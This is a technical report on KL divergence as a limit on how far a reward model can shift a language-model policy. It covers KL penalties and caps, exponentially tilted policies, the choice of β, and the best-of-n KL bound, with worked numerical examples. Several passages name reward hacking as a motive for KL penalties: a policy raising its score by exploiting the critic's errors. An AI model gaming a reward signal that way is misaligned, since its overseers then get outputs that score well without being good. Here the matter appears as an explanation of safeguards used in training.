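# KL divergence as a limit on how far a learned value can move a policy

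## Policies, critics and KL divergence

Suppose a language model writes 16 separate answers to a question. A second network, trained to predict what people like, scores each answer, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The language model is unchanged, but the system as a whole behaves differently, because answers that the model rarely writes but that score well now appear often. The usual measure of this difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two systems give to the same outputs.

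Engineers can use a learned score to pick the best of several answers from a model, but more often they train the model against the score, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind ChatGPT and most later assistants. In either case they want a higher score without changing the model too much, so they track the KL divergence and often limit it. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes of spending a "KL budget" and says that most RLHF implementations use a KL penalty as of 2026.

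### Policies and critics

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves through rewards. The system follows a policy π(a|s), which gives the probability of each action a in each state s. A language model is a policy in two equivalent ways. In the first, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). In the second, the state is the prompt and the action is the complete answer, whose probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The reference policy π_ref, also called the base policy, is the policy before any learned score modifies it.

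In a task with many steps, each action brings a reward, and the return is the sum of the rewards from some point onwards, usually with later rewards discounted. The action value Q(s,a) is the average return after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The state value V(s) is the average of Q(s,a) over the actions the policy would take. *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018) uses this relation. The advantage is A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

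Suppose a right answer to a quiz question earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If a policy is right half the time, the state value is 0.5 and a right answer has an advantage of +0.5. Once the policy is right 90% of the time, the state value is 0.9 and a right answer has an advantage of +0.1. Advantages are measured against the policy's own average reward, so they average to zero under that policy.

Nobody knows these quantities exactly except in small tasks, so a network has to estimate them. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) fits a network for V to the returns that past policies collected, and takes the advantage of a recorded action to be its observed return minus the network's estimate.

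Preference training uses a reward model in place of an environment that provides rewards. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The difference between its scores for two summaries is its estimate of the log odds that a person prefers the first, so if the first scores one point higher, the predicted probability is 73%. The model scores only finished summaries. As Lambert describes it, this changes the usual set-up so that the prompt is the whole state, the answer is a single action, no further state follows, and there is normally no discount. The return is then that single score. A reward model's score for an answer therefore serves as an action value, and subtracting the policy's average score on that prompt gives an advantage. The subtraction shifts the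 scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount, so it doesn't change their order.

This report uses the word "critic", and the symbol v, for any learned function that scores an output or an action. One system can contain several critics. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, train a reward model and a separate value network, which starts from the reward model's parameters. All critics are approximations. True quality, meaning what the designers want, enters the training objective only through the critic's estimate of it.

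### What KL divergence measures

For a new policy π and a reference policy π_ref, the divergence on a given prompt is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) ln [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. The fraction is the probability ratio of an output. In words: draw an output from the new policy, take the natural logarithm of its probability ratio, and average over many draws. Engineers estimate it in just this way, by running sampled answers through both models and comparing the log probabilities. With many prompts they average over the prompts as well. The result is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

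Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use a toy model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Suppose some process moves such a model from 50/50 to 90/10 in favour of the better output. (Keeping the best of three or four samples would do about that.)

| Output | Reference probability | New probability | Ratio | ln ratio | New probability × ln ratio |
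|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.588 | 0.529 |
| Worse | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −1.609 | −0.161 |

The last column adds up to 0.368, so the KL divergence is about 0.37 nats. A single output's term can be negative, as one of the two is here, but the sum over all outputs is never below zero.

A nat is easier to understand as an amount of evidence. Suppose an observer knows both policies but not which one is producing the outputs, and starts at even odds. Each better output multiplies the odds in favour of the new policy by 1.8, and each worse output multiplies them by 0.2. If the new policy is producing the outputs, the natural log of the odds rises by 0.368 per output on average. This average evidence per output is the KL divergence. Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to a log of 4.6, so the observer will typically need 12 or 13 outputs to reach them. Solomon Kullback and Richard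 Leibler presented KL divergence in much this way in 1951, as the mean information for telling two hypotheses apart.

In the opening case, keeping the best of 16 answers creates a divergence of at most ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84 nats, by a bound that Beirami and colleagues prove. On the same reading, a single answer at that bound typically shifts the observer's odds by a factor of about six.

### Direction, and why KL is not a distance

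KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. If the old 50/50 policy produces the outputs, the observer gathers evidence for it at KL(π_ref ‖ π) = 0.511 nats per output and needs only about nine outputs to reach 100 to 1. The evidence builds this quickly because half the outputs are worse ones, and each of those counts five to one against the new policy.

If the new policy always gives the better output, KL(π ‖ π_ref) is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, but KL(π_ref ‖ π) is infinite, because the reference policy sometimes gives the worse output and the new policy never does. KL(π ‖ π_ref) becomes infinite if the new policy can produce an output to which the reference policy gives zero probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, points out that under a KL penalty, an output that is impossible for the reference policy therefore stays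 impossible. So KL(π ‖ π_ref) is small when the new policy stops doing something and large when it starts doing something that the reference policy almost never did.

This direction, which Lambert calls the reverse KL, is the usual one for penalties in RLHF. Ordinary supervised training on example answers uses the opposite direction, minimising a divergence averaged over the examples rather than over the model's own outputs. Abdolmaleki and colleagues point out that the KL in their policy-improvement step also runs in the opposite direction from the one in TRPO and PPO, two widely used training algorithms. KL figures in nats from different papers are comparable only if the papers compute the divergence in the same direction.

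People who train models often speak of "KL distance". Lambert defends the phrase as a convenience but notes that KL divergence doesn't meet the formal requirements for a distance. It isn't symmetric, and it violates the triangle inequality, which says that a detour can never be shorter than the direct route. For example, the divergence is 0.08 nats for a move from 50/50 to 70/30, and 0.12 for a further move to 90/10. These add up to 0.20 nats, but the direct divergence between 50/50 and 90/10 is 0.37. Someone who trained a model in stages, measured each stage from the one before and added up the results would in this case report little more than half the true figure.

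### A price or a cap

Engineers limit KL in two ways. A penalty puts a price on divergence:

maximise E_π[v(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The temperature β is the price of one nat in units of critic score, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. (Notation varies; Abdolmaleki and colleagues write α for it.) A constraint sets a cap ε instead and charges nothing below it:

maximise E_π[v(y)] subject to KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ ε

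*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) includes the penalty in the reward, so the reward for each sampled text is its critic score minus β times the log of its probability ratio. Because the log of a product is a sum, the penalty can be spread over the tokens. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the usual implementation adds the critic's score once, at the end of the answer, and applies the KL penalty at every token.

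A KL penalty and a KL cap respond differently when the critic's scale changes. In the two-output model, the better output might score 1 and the worse one 0. If p is the probability of the better output, a small increase in p raises the average score at a rate of 1 and the KL penalty at a rate of β ln[p/(1−p)]. These rates are equal at 90/10 when β is about 0.46. Doubling the critic's scores doesn't change which output is better or how much anyone prefers it, but at the same β it moves the optimum to almost 99/1 and raises the divergence from 0.37 to 0.63 nats. With a cap of 0.37 nats, the optimum would have stayed at 90/10.

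Abdolmaleki and colleagues say they prefer a cap on KL to a penalty because the relative scale of reward and KL is arbitrary, which makes the penalty coefficient β hard to choose. Ziegler and colleagues deal with part of the problem by rescaling their reward model so that its scores have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's outputs. Even so, training runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences.

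Their remedy was a controller that adjusts β, the weight on the KL penalty, until the divergence reaches a target. After each step, it calculates the relative error between the current KL and the target, clips it to 20% in either direction, and raises or lowers β by a tenth of the result, so by at most 2%. In one set of experiments, the target was 8 nats for 24-token continuations, an average of a third of a nat per token. This is nearly as large a shift as moving from 50/50 to 90/10 at every token.

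A cap on KL divergence and a penalty on it are closely related mathematically. Peng and colleagues start from a cap, ε, and use a Lagrange multiplier, β, to turn it into a penalty in the objective. For every cap tight enough to bind, some β gives the same solution, which is the reference policy reweighted by exp(v/β). But that β depends on the critic and the policy, so it has to be found again when either changes. Peng and colleagues instead keep β fixed, which they report works well enough in their experiments. Their algorithm is therefore derived from a cap but runs with a penalty, and it doesn't guarantee any particular ε. When a paper describes a KL constraint, it is worth checking whether its code enforces a cap or applies a penalty.

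### Why limit KL at all

One reason to limit KL divergence is the hope of preserving the base model's abilities. The reference policy already writes fluently and follows instructions, but a critic trained on a narrow set of comparisons may not reward either skill. In their style experiments, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge whether a continuation was, for instance, cheerful, and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. They regard the term as part of the definition of the task. Beirami and colleagues state the general claim strongly: a small divergence is desirable because it "implies that the capabilities of the reference policy are largely preserved".

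A KL limit is also meant to keep the critic's scores reliable. A reward model learns from a limited sample of outputs, and its scores for very different ones are extrapolations. If the policy stays near the outputs the critic has seen, the scores should stay roughly right. Stiennon and colleagues give this as a purpose of their KL term, and *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) justifies its penalty by pointing to cases in which the model of human preferences is more accurate on the reference policy's responses. Peng and colleagues have a related concern about advantages. They estimate how much a new policy improves on the old one using states that the old policy visited, and this estimate is reliable only while the two policies remain close.

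Authors often cite the two aims of the KL penalty together. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025), for example, lists preventing reward hacking (raising the score by exploiting the critic's errors) alongside maintaining linguistic competence. A lesser aim, which Ziegler et al. and Stiennon et al. both mention, is to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single answer, since concentrating all probability on one output raises that output's probability ratio.

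A KL limit is meant to preserve the policy's abilities and keep the critic reliable, but these goals require different measurements. Preserving abilities depends on how far the policy is from the base model, while the critic's reliability depends on how far the policy is from the data the critic was trained on. In the runs where Ziegler and colleagues took all their comparisons from the original language model, one number could serve for both. Stiennon and colleagues showed their labellers summaries from the initial policy, later policies, other baselines and human writers, so their critic was trained on many summaries unlike the reference policy's usual output. A critic can also be unreliable close to the reference policy. For example, a reward model trained on another system's answers may have to extrapolate even before training moves the policy away from its reference.

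## The exponentially tilted policy and its KL divergence

For a given critic, reference policy and temperature, the KL-penalised objective has exactly one best policy. To build it, multiply each output's reference probability by exp(v/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π_β(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(v(y)/β) / Z

Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp(v(y)/β)

The tilted policy multiplies the reference policy's probability of each output by exp(v/β), where v is the output's score, and divides by a normaliser Z. Z is the average of exp(v/β) over the reference policy's outputs, and each prompt has its own Z. The formula works whenever Z is finite, which is always true for bounded scores. If one output scores β points higher than another, the tilt multiplies the odds of the first against the second by e, or about 2.7. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt multiplies Z and the numerators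 by the same factor, so raw scores and advantages produce the same tilted policy.

### Why the tilted policy is optimal

The usual derivation relies on a Lagrange multiplier. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so add the term μ(Σ_y π(y) − 1) to the objective and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

v(y) − β ( ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + 1 ) + μ = 0

Since β and μ are the same for every output, *From Approximation to Emergence* combines the terms that don't depend on y into a constant C, which leaves ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] = v(y)/β + C. Exponentiating both sides gives the tilted policy, and C must equal −ln Z for the probabilities to add up to 1. The expected score is linear in π and the KL divergence is convex, so the objective is concave and this stationary point is its maximum.

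A second derivation avoids calculus. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, use it, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Solve the formula for the score, which gives v(y) = β ln[π_β(y)/π_ref(y)] + β ln Z, and substitute this into the objective for an arbitrary policy π. The reference probabilities cancel:

E_π[v] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π_β)

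The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The second is zero when π is the tilted policy and negative otherwise, so the tilted policy is the unique maximiser and the maximum is β ln Z. For any other policy, the size of the second term is its shortfall from that maximum. If a training run at β = 0.2 stops at a policy whose divergence from π_β is half a nat, its objective is 0.1 below the maximum. This divergence is measured from the tilted policy, whereas the penalty measures divergence from the reference policy.

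The same identity settles what happens under a cap. Write it once for π and once for π_β, and subtract:

E_{π_β}[v] − E_π[v] = β [ KL(π_β ‖ π_ref) − KL(π ‖ π_ref) ] + β KL(π ‖ π_β)

If π's KL divergence from the reference policy is no greater than π_β's, neither term on the right can be negative. No such policy therefore has a higher expected score than π_β, and only π_β itself achieves that score. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) also conclude in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that a policy within this KL budget whose score is within δ points of the best possible has a divergence of at most δ/β from the tilted policy. Two methods that both get close to the optimum must therefore produce similar outputs, even if they work differently.

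Yang and colleagues illustrate the geometry with three outputs, whose reference probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and a KL limit of 0.11 nats. The tilted policy reaches this limit at β ≈ 1.41. For comparison, the last column below shows a policy with the same KL divergence that leaves the third output's probability unchanged.

| | Score | Reference | Tilted | Third output fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
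| Output 1 | −0.41 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Output 2 | −2.20 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Output 3 | −1.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| KL from reference | | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Expected score | | −1.492 | −1.190 | −1.199 |

The tilted policy scores only 0.009 points higher because the two policies are nearly the same. By the identity, the divergence between them is 0.009/1.41, or about 0.006 nats. The third output loses probability under the tilt even though it isn't the worst, because an output gains probability only if its score exceeds β ln Z, which here is −1.35.

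### What the tilt costs

The log of an output's probability ratio under the tilt is v/β − ln Z. Averaging this over the tilted policy's outputs gives the KL divergence:

KL(π_β ‖ π_ref) = E_{π_β}[v]/β − ln Z

For example, a model might answer a maths question correctly 1% of the time, with a critic that scores correct answers 1 and all others 0. At β = 0.2, the tilt multiplies the weight of a correct answer by exp(5), or about 148. Then Z = 0.99 + 0.01 × 148.4 = 2.474, and the probability of a correct answer becomes 1.484/2.474, or about 0.60. The KL divergence of the tilted policy from the original is 0.60 × 5 − ln 2.474, or about 2.1 nats. Wrong answers fall from 99% of outputs to 40%, but their proportions relative to one another stay the same because the critic gives them all the same score.

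To see how the cost grows, let λ = 1/β, so that λ = 0 means no tilt at all. Differentiating ln Z with respect to λ gives the expected score under the tilted policy, and differentiating once more gives the variance of the score under that policy. The cost is λ E_{π_β}[v] − ln Z, so its derivative is

dKL/dλ = E_{π_β}[v] + λ Var_{π_β}(v) − E_{π_β}[v] = λ Var_{π_β}(v)

The divergence therefore rises as the tilt strengthens, unless the critic gives all outputs the same score. The expected score rises at the rate Var_{π_β}(v). Dividing this by the rate at which the divergence rises shows that a small further increase in divergence raises the expected score by 1/λ, or β, points per nat, which matches β's role as the penalty per nat. Earlier increases raised the score by more per nat. In the maths example, the whole tilt adds 0.59 points for 2.09 nats, an average of 0.28 points per nat, while further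 divergence would at first add only 0.2 points per nat.

Two shortcuts follow from the derivative. If the tilt is small, the variance is still close to its value under the reference policy, and integrating λ times a constant gives

KL ≈ Var_{π_ref}(v) / (2β²)

If the scores lie within a range R, their variance can't exceed R²/4 under any policy, so integrating gives a cap:

KL ≤ R² / (8β²)

For the maths question, with R = 1, the exact cost and the two shortcuts compare as follows.

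| β | Probability correct | KL (nats) | Small-tilt estimate | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.069 | 0.077 | 0.020 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.355 | 0.99 | 0.079 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.600 | 2.09 | 0.124 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.996 | 4.56 | 0.495 | 12.5 |

At β = 0.2 the small-tilt estimate, which uses the variance of the score under the reference policy, is too low by a factor of 17. That variance is only 0.0099 because correct answers are rare, but it rises towards 0.25 as the tilt makes them common. The cap is never too low, but it is loose because it assumes the largest possible variance throughout.

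The exact KL divergence levels off below ln 100, or 4.61 nats, which is the divergence of a policy that always answers correctly. As β falls towards zero, the tilted policy keeps only the top-scoring outputs, in the reference policy's proportions, and the divergence approaches minus the log of their combined reference probability. This limit can be modest for a question with a short answer. But if a single 100-token text has the top score, and the reference policy gives each of its tokens a probability of one half, the limit is 69 nats. Korbak and colleagues use the term "distribution collapse" for the end state in which a model produces only the highest-scoring text, and point out that maximising even a perfect critic's score without a penalty leads to it.

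### Gaussian scores

Reward models usually give a range of scores rather than just 0 or 1, and a Gaussian is the simplest way to describe that range. Suppose the scores v under the reference policy have a Gaussian distribution with mean m and variance σ². The tilt multiplies this density by exp(v/β), and completing the square in the exponent shows that the tilted distribution is also Gaussian, with the same variance and a mean of m + σ²/β.

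The gain in expected score is therefore σ²/β. Because the variance never changes, the small-tilt formula is exact here and the cost is σ²/(2β²). (The shift in scores accounts for all of the divergence, since outputs with equal scores have equal probability ratios.) With σ = 1, the numbers are easy to remember:

| β | Gain in score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 8 |

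Eliminating β gives gain = σ√(2·KL), so doubling the gain quadruples the KL divergence, and a plot of the score against the square root of the divergence is a straight line. Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that the average reward during RLHF rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL, a result that Korbak and colleagues list among the things their own account doesn't yet explain. Tilted policies with Gaussian scores would produce this pattern, although a policy partway through training needn't be tilted. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, shows that the same expression is an upper bound on the gain for a wider class of score distributions.

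The Gaussian formulas must eventually fail for a real model, because they let the score rise without limit, whereas any real set of answers has a highest score. They fail sooner if the high scores belong to a rare, separate group of outputs, as in the maths example.

### Why β is not a budget

The tilted policy depends on v and β only through the ratio v/β, so doubling the critic's scores has the same effect as halving β. This is why doubling them moved the optimum in the earlier two-output model. In the maths example, doubling the scores at β = 0.2 would raise the KL divergence from 2.09 to 4.56 nats. A reward model's scale depends on its training, and labellers who agree more often tend to produce a critic with larger score differences.

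Rescaling the critic to a variance of 1, as Ziegler and colleagues did, only partly solves this problem, because the KL divergence also depends on the shape of the score distribution. At β = 1, Gaussian scores with unit variance give a KL divergence of 0.5 nats. The scores in the maths example, scaled up to unit variance, give 4.56 nats at the same β.

The cost varies between prompts, too, even with a single critic and a fixed β. Suppose that the critic still gives 1 or 0 and β is 0.2, but that the questions differ in difficulty:

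| Probability correct, reference | Probability correct, tilted | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.993 | 0.65 |
| 0.01 | 0.600 | 2.09 |
| 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.51 |
| 0.0001 | 0.015 | 0.06 |

The policy already answers the easiest question correctly almost every time, so it has little room to change. On the hardest, multiplying the odds by 148 still leaves a correct answer unlikely, so the policy hardly moves. Most of the divergence comes from the third question, which is between these two in difficulty, because the same factor makes a rare correct answer the usual one. The average over the five questions is 0.68 nats, less than a third of the divergence on the third question.

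Mroueh caps the average divergence over prompts, so a single multiplier β serves for all of them. This gives the highest total score for a given total divergence, because the last bit of divergence adds β points per nat on every prompt, and moving some of it from one prompt to another would gain nothing. Yang and colleagues instead cap the divergence on each prompt separately, so β has to vary. With a separate cap of 0.68 nats on each of the five questions, the model would get the third right only 27% of the time instead of 60%, but its accuracy on the hardest would rise from 1.5% to 11%. The drawback of an average cap is that small changes on most prompts can offset a large change on a few.

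*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) takes the individual approach in direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. For each pair, the method either keeps the current β or moves it up or down, and after each batch it resets the baseline β to the batch's average. To judge what a different β would do, it uses a convenient property of tilted policies. Dividing β by k gives

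π_{β/k}(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1−k) · π_β(y)^k

so the reference policy and one tilted policy together determine all the others. With k = 2, for example, one can work out the effect of halving β without training another model. The paper applies this relation token by token, which makes it an approximation for whole answers.

### Finding the β that meets a target

The divergence falls steadily as β rises, so bisection can find the β that meets a target in nats. For the question with a 1% success rate and a target of 1 nat, the search can start from the range 0.1 to 0.5. The midpoint, 0.3, gives 0.50 nats, so β has to be lower. The next midpoint, 0.2, gives 2.09 nats, so β has to be higher. At 0.25 the divergence is 0.99 nats, which is close enough for most purposes, and the model is right about 36% of the time. No β reaches a target above 4.61 nats on this question. For Gaussian scores, no search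 is needed because β = σ/√(2ε) meets a target of ε exactly. The 8-nat target that Ziegler and colleagues used would correspond to β = 0.25 if scores on each prompt were Gaussian with unit variance and training reached the optimum.

Algorithms in robotics and game playing usually find β by minimising a function of it, known as the dual:

g(β) = βε + β ln Z

The function g is convex, with slope ε − KL(π_β ‖ π_ref). The slope is negative when the divergence is above ε and positive when it is below, so g has its minimum where the divergence equals ε. *Relative Entropy Policy Search* (Peters, Mülling and Altun, 2010) took this approach. The user supplies ε, and a standard optimiser finds the temperature and the value function together. *V-MPO* (2019) uses the dual as a loss and trains the temperature alongside the policy.

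Published duals differ in where they average over states. Peters and colleagues and *V-MPO* average inside the logarithm, which caps the divergence of the joint distribution over states and actions. *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration* (2018) and *SPO* (2024) take the logarithm of each state's normaliser and then average, which caps the mean over states of the divergence between action distributions. The second version is the natural choice for a language model answering users, because training doesn't change which prompts people send.

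A cap has also been easier to tune in practice. *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration* describes tuning the temperature directly as difficult. *SPO* reports that ε was far easier to choose than a penalty weight, and that one value of ε worked in every environment it tested.

Nobody can compute Z exactly for a language model writing long answers. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) point out that drawing even one token from the tilted policy requires summing over every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. Exact tilting is possible when there are few possible answers. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) restricted a vision-language model to the letters A to E on multiple-choice science questions so they could sample from the tilted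 distribution exactly.

In other cases, one can estimate the divergence from samples. One draws n answers from the reference policy, scores them, gives each the weight w_i = exp(v_i/β) divided by the sum of all n such terms, and computes Σ w_i ln(n·w_i). This needs only the scores, but the estimate can never exceed ln n nats, however strong the tilt, so 16 samples can't give an estimate above 2.8 nats. The samples may also include none of the high-scoring outputs. In the maths example, 64 samples contain no correct answer 53% of the time, and the estimate is then zero at every β, although the true divergence at β = 0.2 is 2.09 nats. Someone who lowered β until such an estimate reached the target divergence would overshoot it. Measuring the trained policy's divergence directly, as in the controller that Ziegler and colleagues built, avoids this error but is possible only after training has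 begun.

### Where the formula came from

The formula reached language models from robotics. In *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, Peters and Schaal (2007) wanted a method that robots could use while learning, without trying out random policies. They generalised a framework by Dayan and Hinton that treats reinforcement learning as expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternates between reweighting data and refitting a model. Peng and colleagues describe the resulting method as fitting the next policy to the current policy's actions, with each action weighted by exp(return/β). Their description doesn't include a KL limit, but the weights are those of the tilted policy.

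Three years later, *Relative Entropy Policy Search* derived the same weights from an explicit limit, ε, on the KL divergence. Peters and colleagues argued that improving a policy tends to discard information from earlier experience, and they used the limit to reduce that loss. They warned that too large an ε can destroy the policy. In a simulated table-tennis task, their method learned to choose among a set of strokes. The outcome depended heavily on the starting policy, as expected of a method that can only reweight what the policy already does. From a success rate of about 24%, it could settle too early at about 39%, while better starting policies led to rates of up to 59%.

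Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as a Bayesian update in which the reference policy is the prior, exp(v/β) is the evidence and the tilted policy is the posterior. In their example, the score is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, the tilted policy is then the base model's distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive, and Z is the probability that a random text from the base model is inoffensive. In the maths example, the prior odds of a correct answer are 1 to 99, and the evidence multiplies them by 148. This gives posterior odds of 148 to 99, a probability of about 60%.

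Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that maximising reward without a KL term makes the model collapse, while methods that minimise a divergence from a target distribution work well even if they can't be written as reinforcement learning. They also argue that separating the choice of target from the training makes it easier to trace a bad result, either to a critic that fails to capture people's preferences or to training that fails to reach the tilted policy. Later papers have adopted the formula for this policy. Wang and colleagues, for example, credit it to Korbak and colleagues and extend it by also raising the reference probabilities to a power.

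The Bayesian reading explains the form of the penalty but not how large β should be, and Korbak and colleagues admit that it offers little help with such settings. Lowering β amounts to counting the same evidence several times. A one-point lead from a reward model means odds of 2.7 to 1 that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. At β = 1, the tilt shifts the odds between the two answers by that factor. At β = 0.1, it shifts them by a factor of 22,000, as if ten independent judges had each given the same evidence.

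## The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling and threshold filters

Best-of-n sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of n independent outputs from the reference policy, needs neither a temperature nor a normaliser. If π_n is the resulting policy, the number of samples alone limits its divergence:

KL(π_n ‖ π_ref) ≤ ln n − (n−1)/n

The earlier limit of 1.84 nats for 16 samples comes from this formula and holds for any prompt and any critic. A threshold filter, which keeps only the top fraction q of outputs, has a KL divergence of ln(1/q).

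### Deriving the best-of-n formula

An output's score quantile, u, is the fraction of the reference policy's outputs that score no higher than it. An output with u = 0.9 scores at least as well as 90% of them. We assume for now that scores are continuous, so that no two outputs tie. The quantiles of the reference policy's outputs are then spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The winner's quantile is below u only if all n samples are below u, which happens with probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile:

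n·u^(n−1)

Under the reference policy the density of u is 1 everywhere, so n·u^(n−1) is also the ratio of best-of-n to reference probability for an output at quantile u. With n = 16, the ratio is 16 for the very best outputs, 1 at about the 83rd percentile and 1/2,048 at the median. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, point out that best-of-n and exponential tilting both multiply the reference probabilities by an increasing function of the score and differ only in which function they use.

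The KL divergence is the log of the probability ratio, averaged over winners:

KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · [ln n + (n−1)·ln u] du

The first term in the brackets is constant and contributes ln n. Integration by parts shows that ln u averages −1/n over winners, so the second term contributes −(n−1)/n. If every winner came from the very top of the distribution, the divergence would be ln n. Some batches contain no sample that good, which reduces the divergence by almost one nat when n is large.

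| n | KL (nats) | Share of outputs that become more likely |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 37% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 17% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 6.4% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.7% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.02% |

Each further nat multiplies the number of samples by about 2.7. Reaching the 8 nats that Ziegler and colleagues set as a target in training would take about 8,100 samples for every answer. Few systems can afford that, so in practice computing costs usually keep the divergence of best-of-n low. (Selecting block by block, instead of once per answer, multiplies the limit by the expected number of blocks.)

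### Why the formula is only an upper bound

For several years, researchers mistakenly treated the formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues list six papers that did so, the earliest by Stiennon and colleagues in 2020. The mistake is easy to make because the derivation is correct for continuous scores, and a reward model's scores look continuous. But a language model with a length limit has a finite number of possible outputs, so some of them must have positive probability. Two of the n samples can then be identical, and a duplicate doesn't add to the critic's choices.

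The counterexample that Beirami and colleagues give is the earlier model with two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n samples are the worse one, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. The divergence is therefore

KL = ln 2 − h(2⁻ⁿ)

where h(p) = −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p) is the entropy of a two-way choice. It never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

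The same thing happens on a smaller scale with any finite set of outputs. If we order the outputs by score, an output with reference probability p occupies an interval of quantiles of width p, from a to b. Best-of-n returns this output when the highest of the n quantiles falls in the interval, so its new probability is bⁿ − aⁿ. The ratio of its new probability to its reference probability is (bⁿ − aⁿ)/(b − a), which is the average of n·u^(n−1) over the interval. The continuous formula uses a higher ratio at the top of the interval than at the bottom, as if identical copies of an output could have different scores.

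The divergence is the average of r·ln r under the reference policy, where r is the probability ratio. Because r·ln r is convex, replacing a range of ratios with their average cannot raise the result. Beirami and colleagues prove the upper bound in essentially this way, by showing that the formula equals the true KL divergence plus a nonnegative term for each output.

Their proof assumes that all outputs have different scores. If different outputs share a score and the system breaks ties at random, the tied outputs behave like copies of a single output and occupy one wide interval. This can matter much more than duplicates. Take the earlier maths question, which the model answers correctly 1% of the time, with a critic that scores correct answers 1 and all others 0. There may be thousands of ways to word each answer, but there are only two scores. Best-of-n is right with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ,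 and the true divergence follows from that:

| n | Formula | True KL, two equally likely outputs | True KL, maths question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 | 4.60 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.69 | 4.61 |

With 16 samples, the formula gives a value nearly seven times too high for the maths question. In 85% of batches no answer is correct, and the system returns an arbitrary wrong one, as the reference policy would.

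The tie-breaking rule affects these figures. Returning the first of the tied outputs is equivalent to choosing one at random, because the samples are independent. Returning the shortest one instead adds length as a second ranking criterion, which moves the true divergence back towards the formula. The bound still holds, because the result is just a finer ranking.

The formula is safe to use for enforcing a KL limit, because the KL divergence of best-of-n never exceeds the value it gives. However, its error biases comparisons between methods. Beirami and colleagues note that published plots of score against KL that use the formula can make best-of-n look worse than it is, but never better.

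### How large the gap can be

Beirami and colleagues also limit the gap between the formula and the true divergence, again for outputs with distinct scores:

gap ≤ 2n(n−1) · Σ_y π_ref(y)²

The sum is the probability that two independent samples are identical. A batch of n samples contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so the right-hand side is four times the expected number of identical pairs. If no output has a probability above δ, the sum is at most δ and the gap is at most 2n(n−1)δ. The formula is therefore nearly exact when n²δ is much less than 1. For 16 samples from a model whose most likely output has a probability of one in a million, the gap is below 0.0005 nats.

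This condition is sufficient for a small gap but not necessary. At n = 1,000 and the same δ, the bound allows a gap of 2 nats, which is too loose to be useful, but the actual gap would be tiny if the model had a million equally likely answers. Beirami and colleagues calculated that, for equally likely outputs, the formula stays close to the actual KL divergence as long as n is well below the number of outputs.

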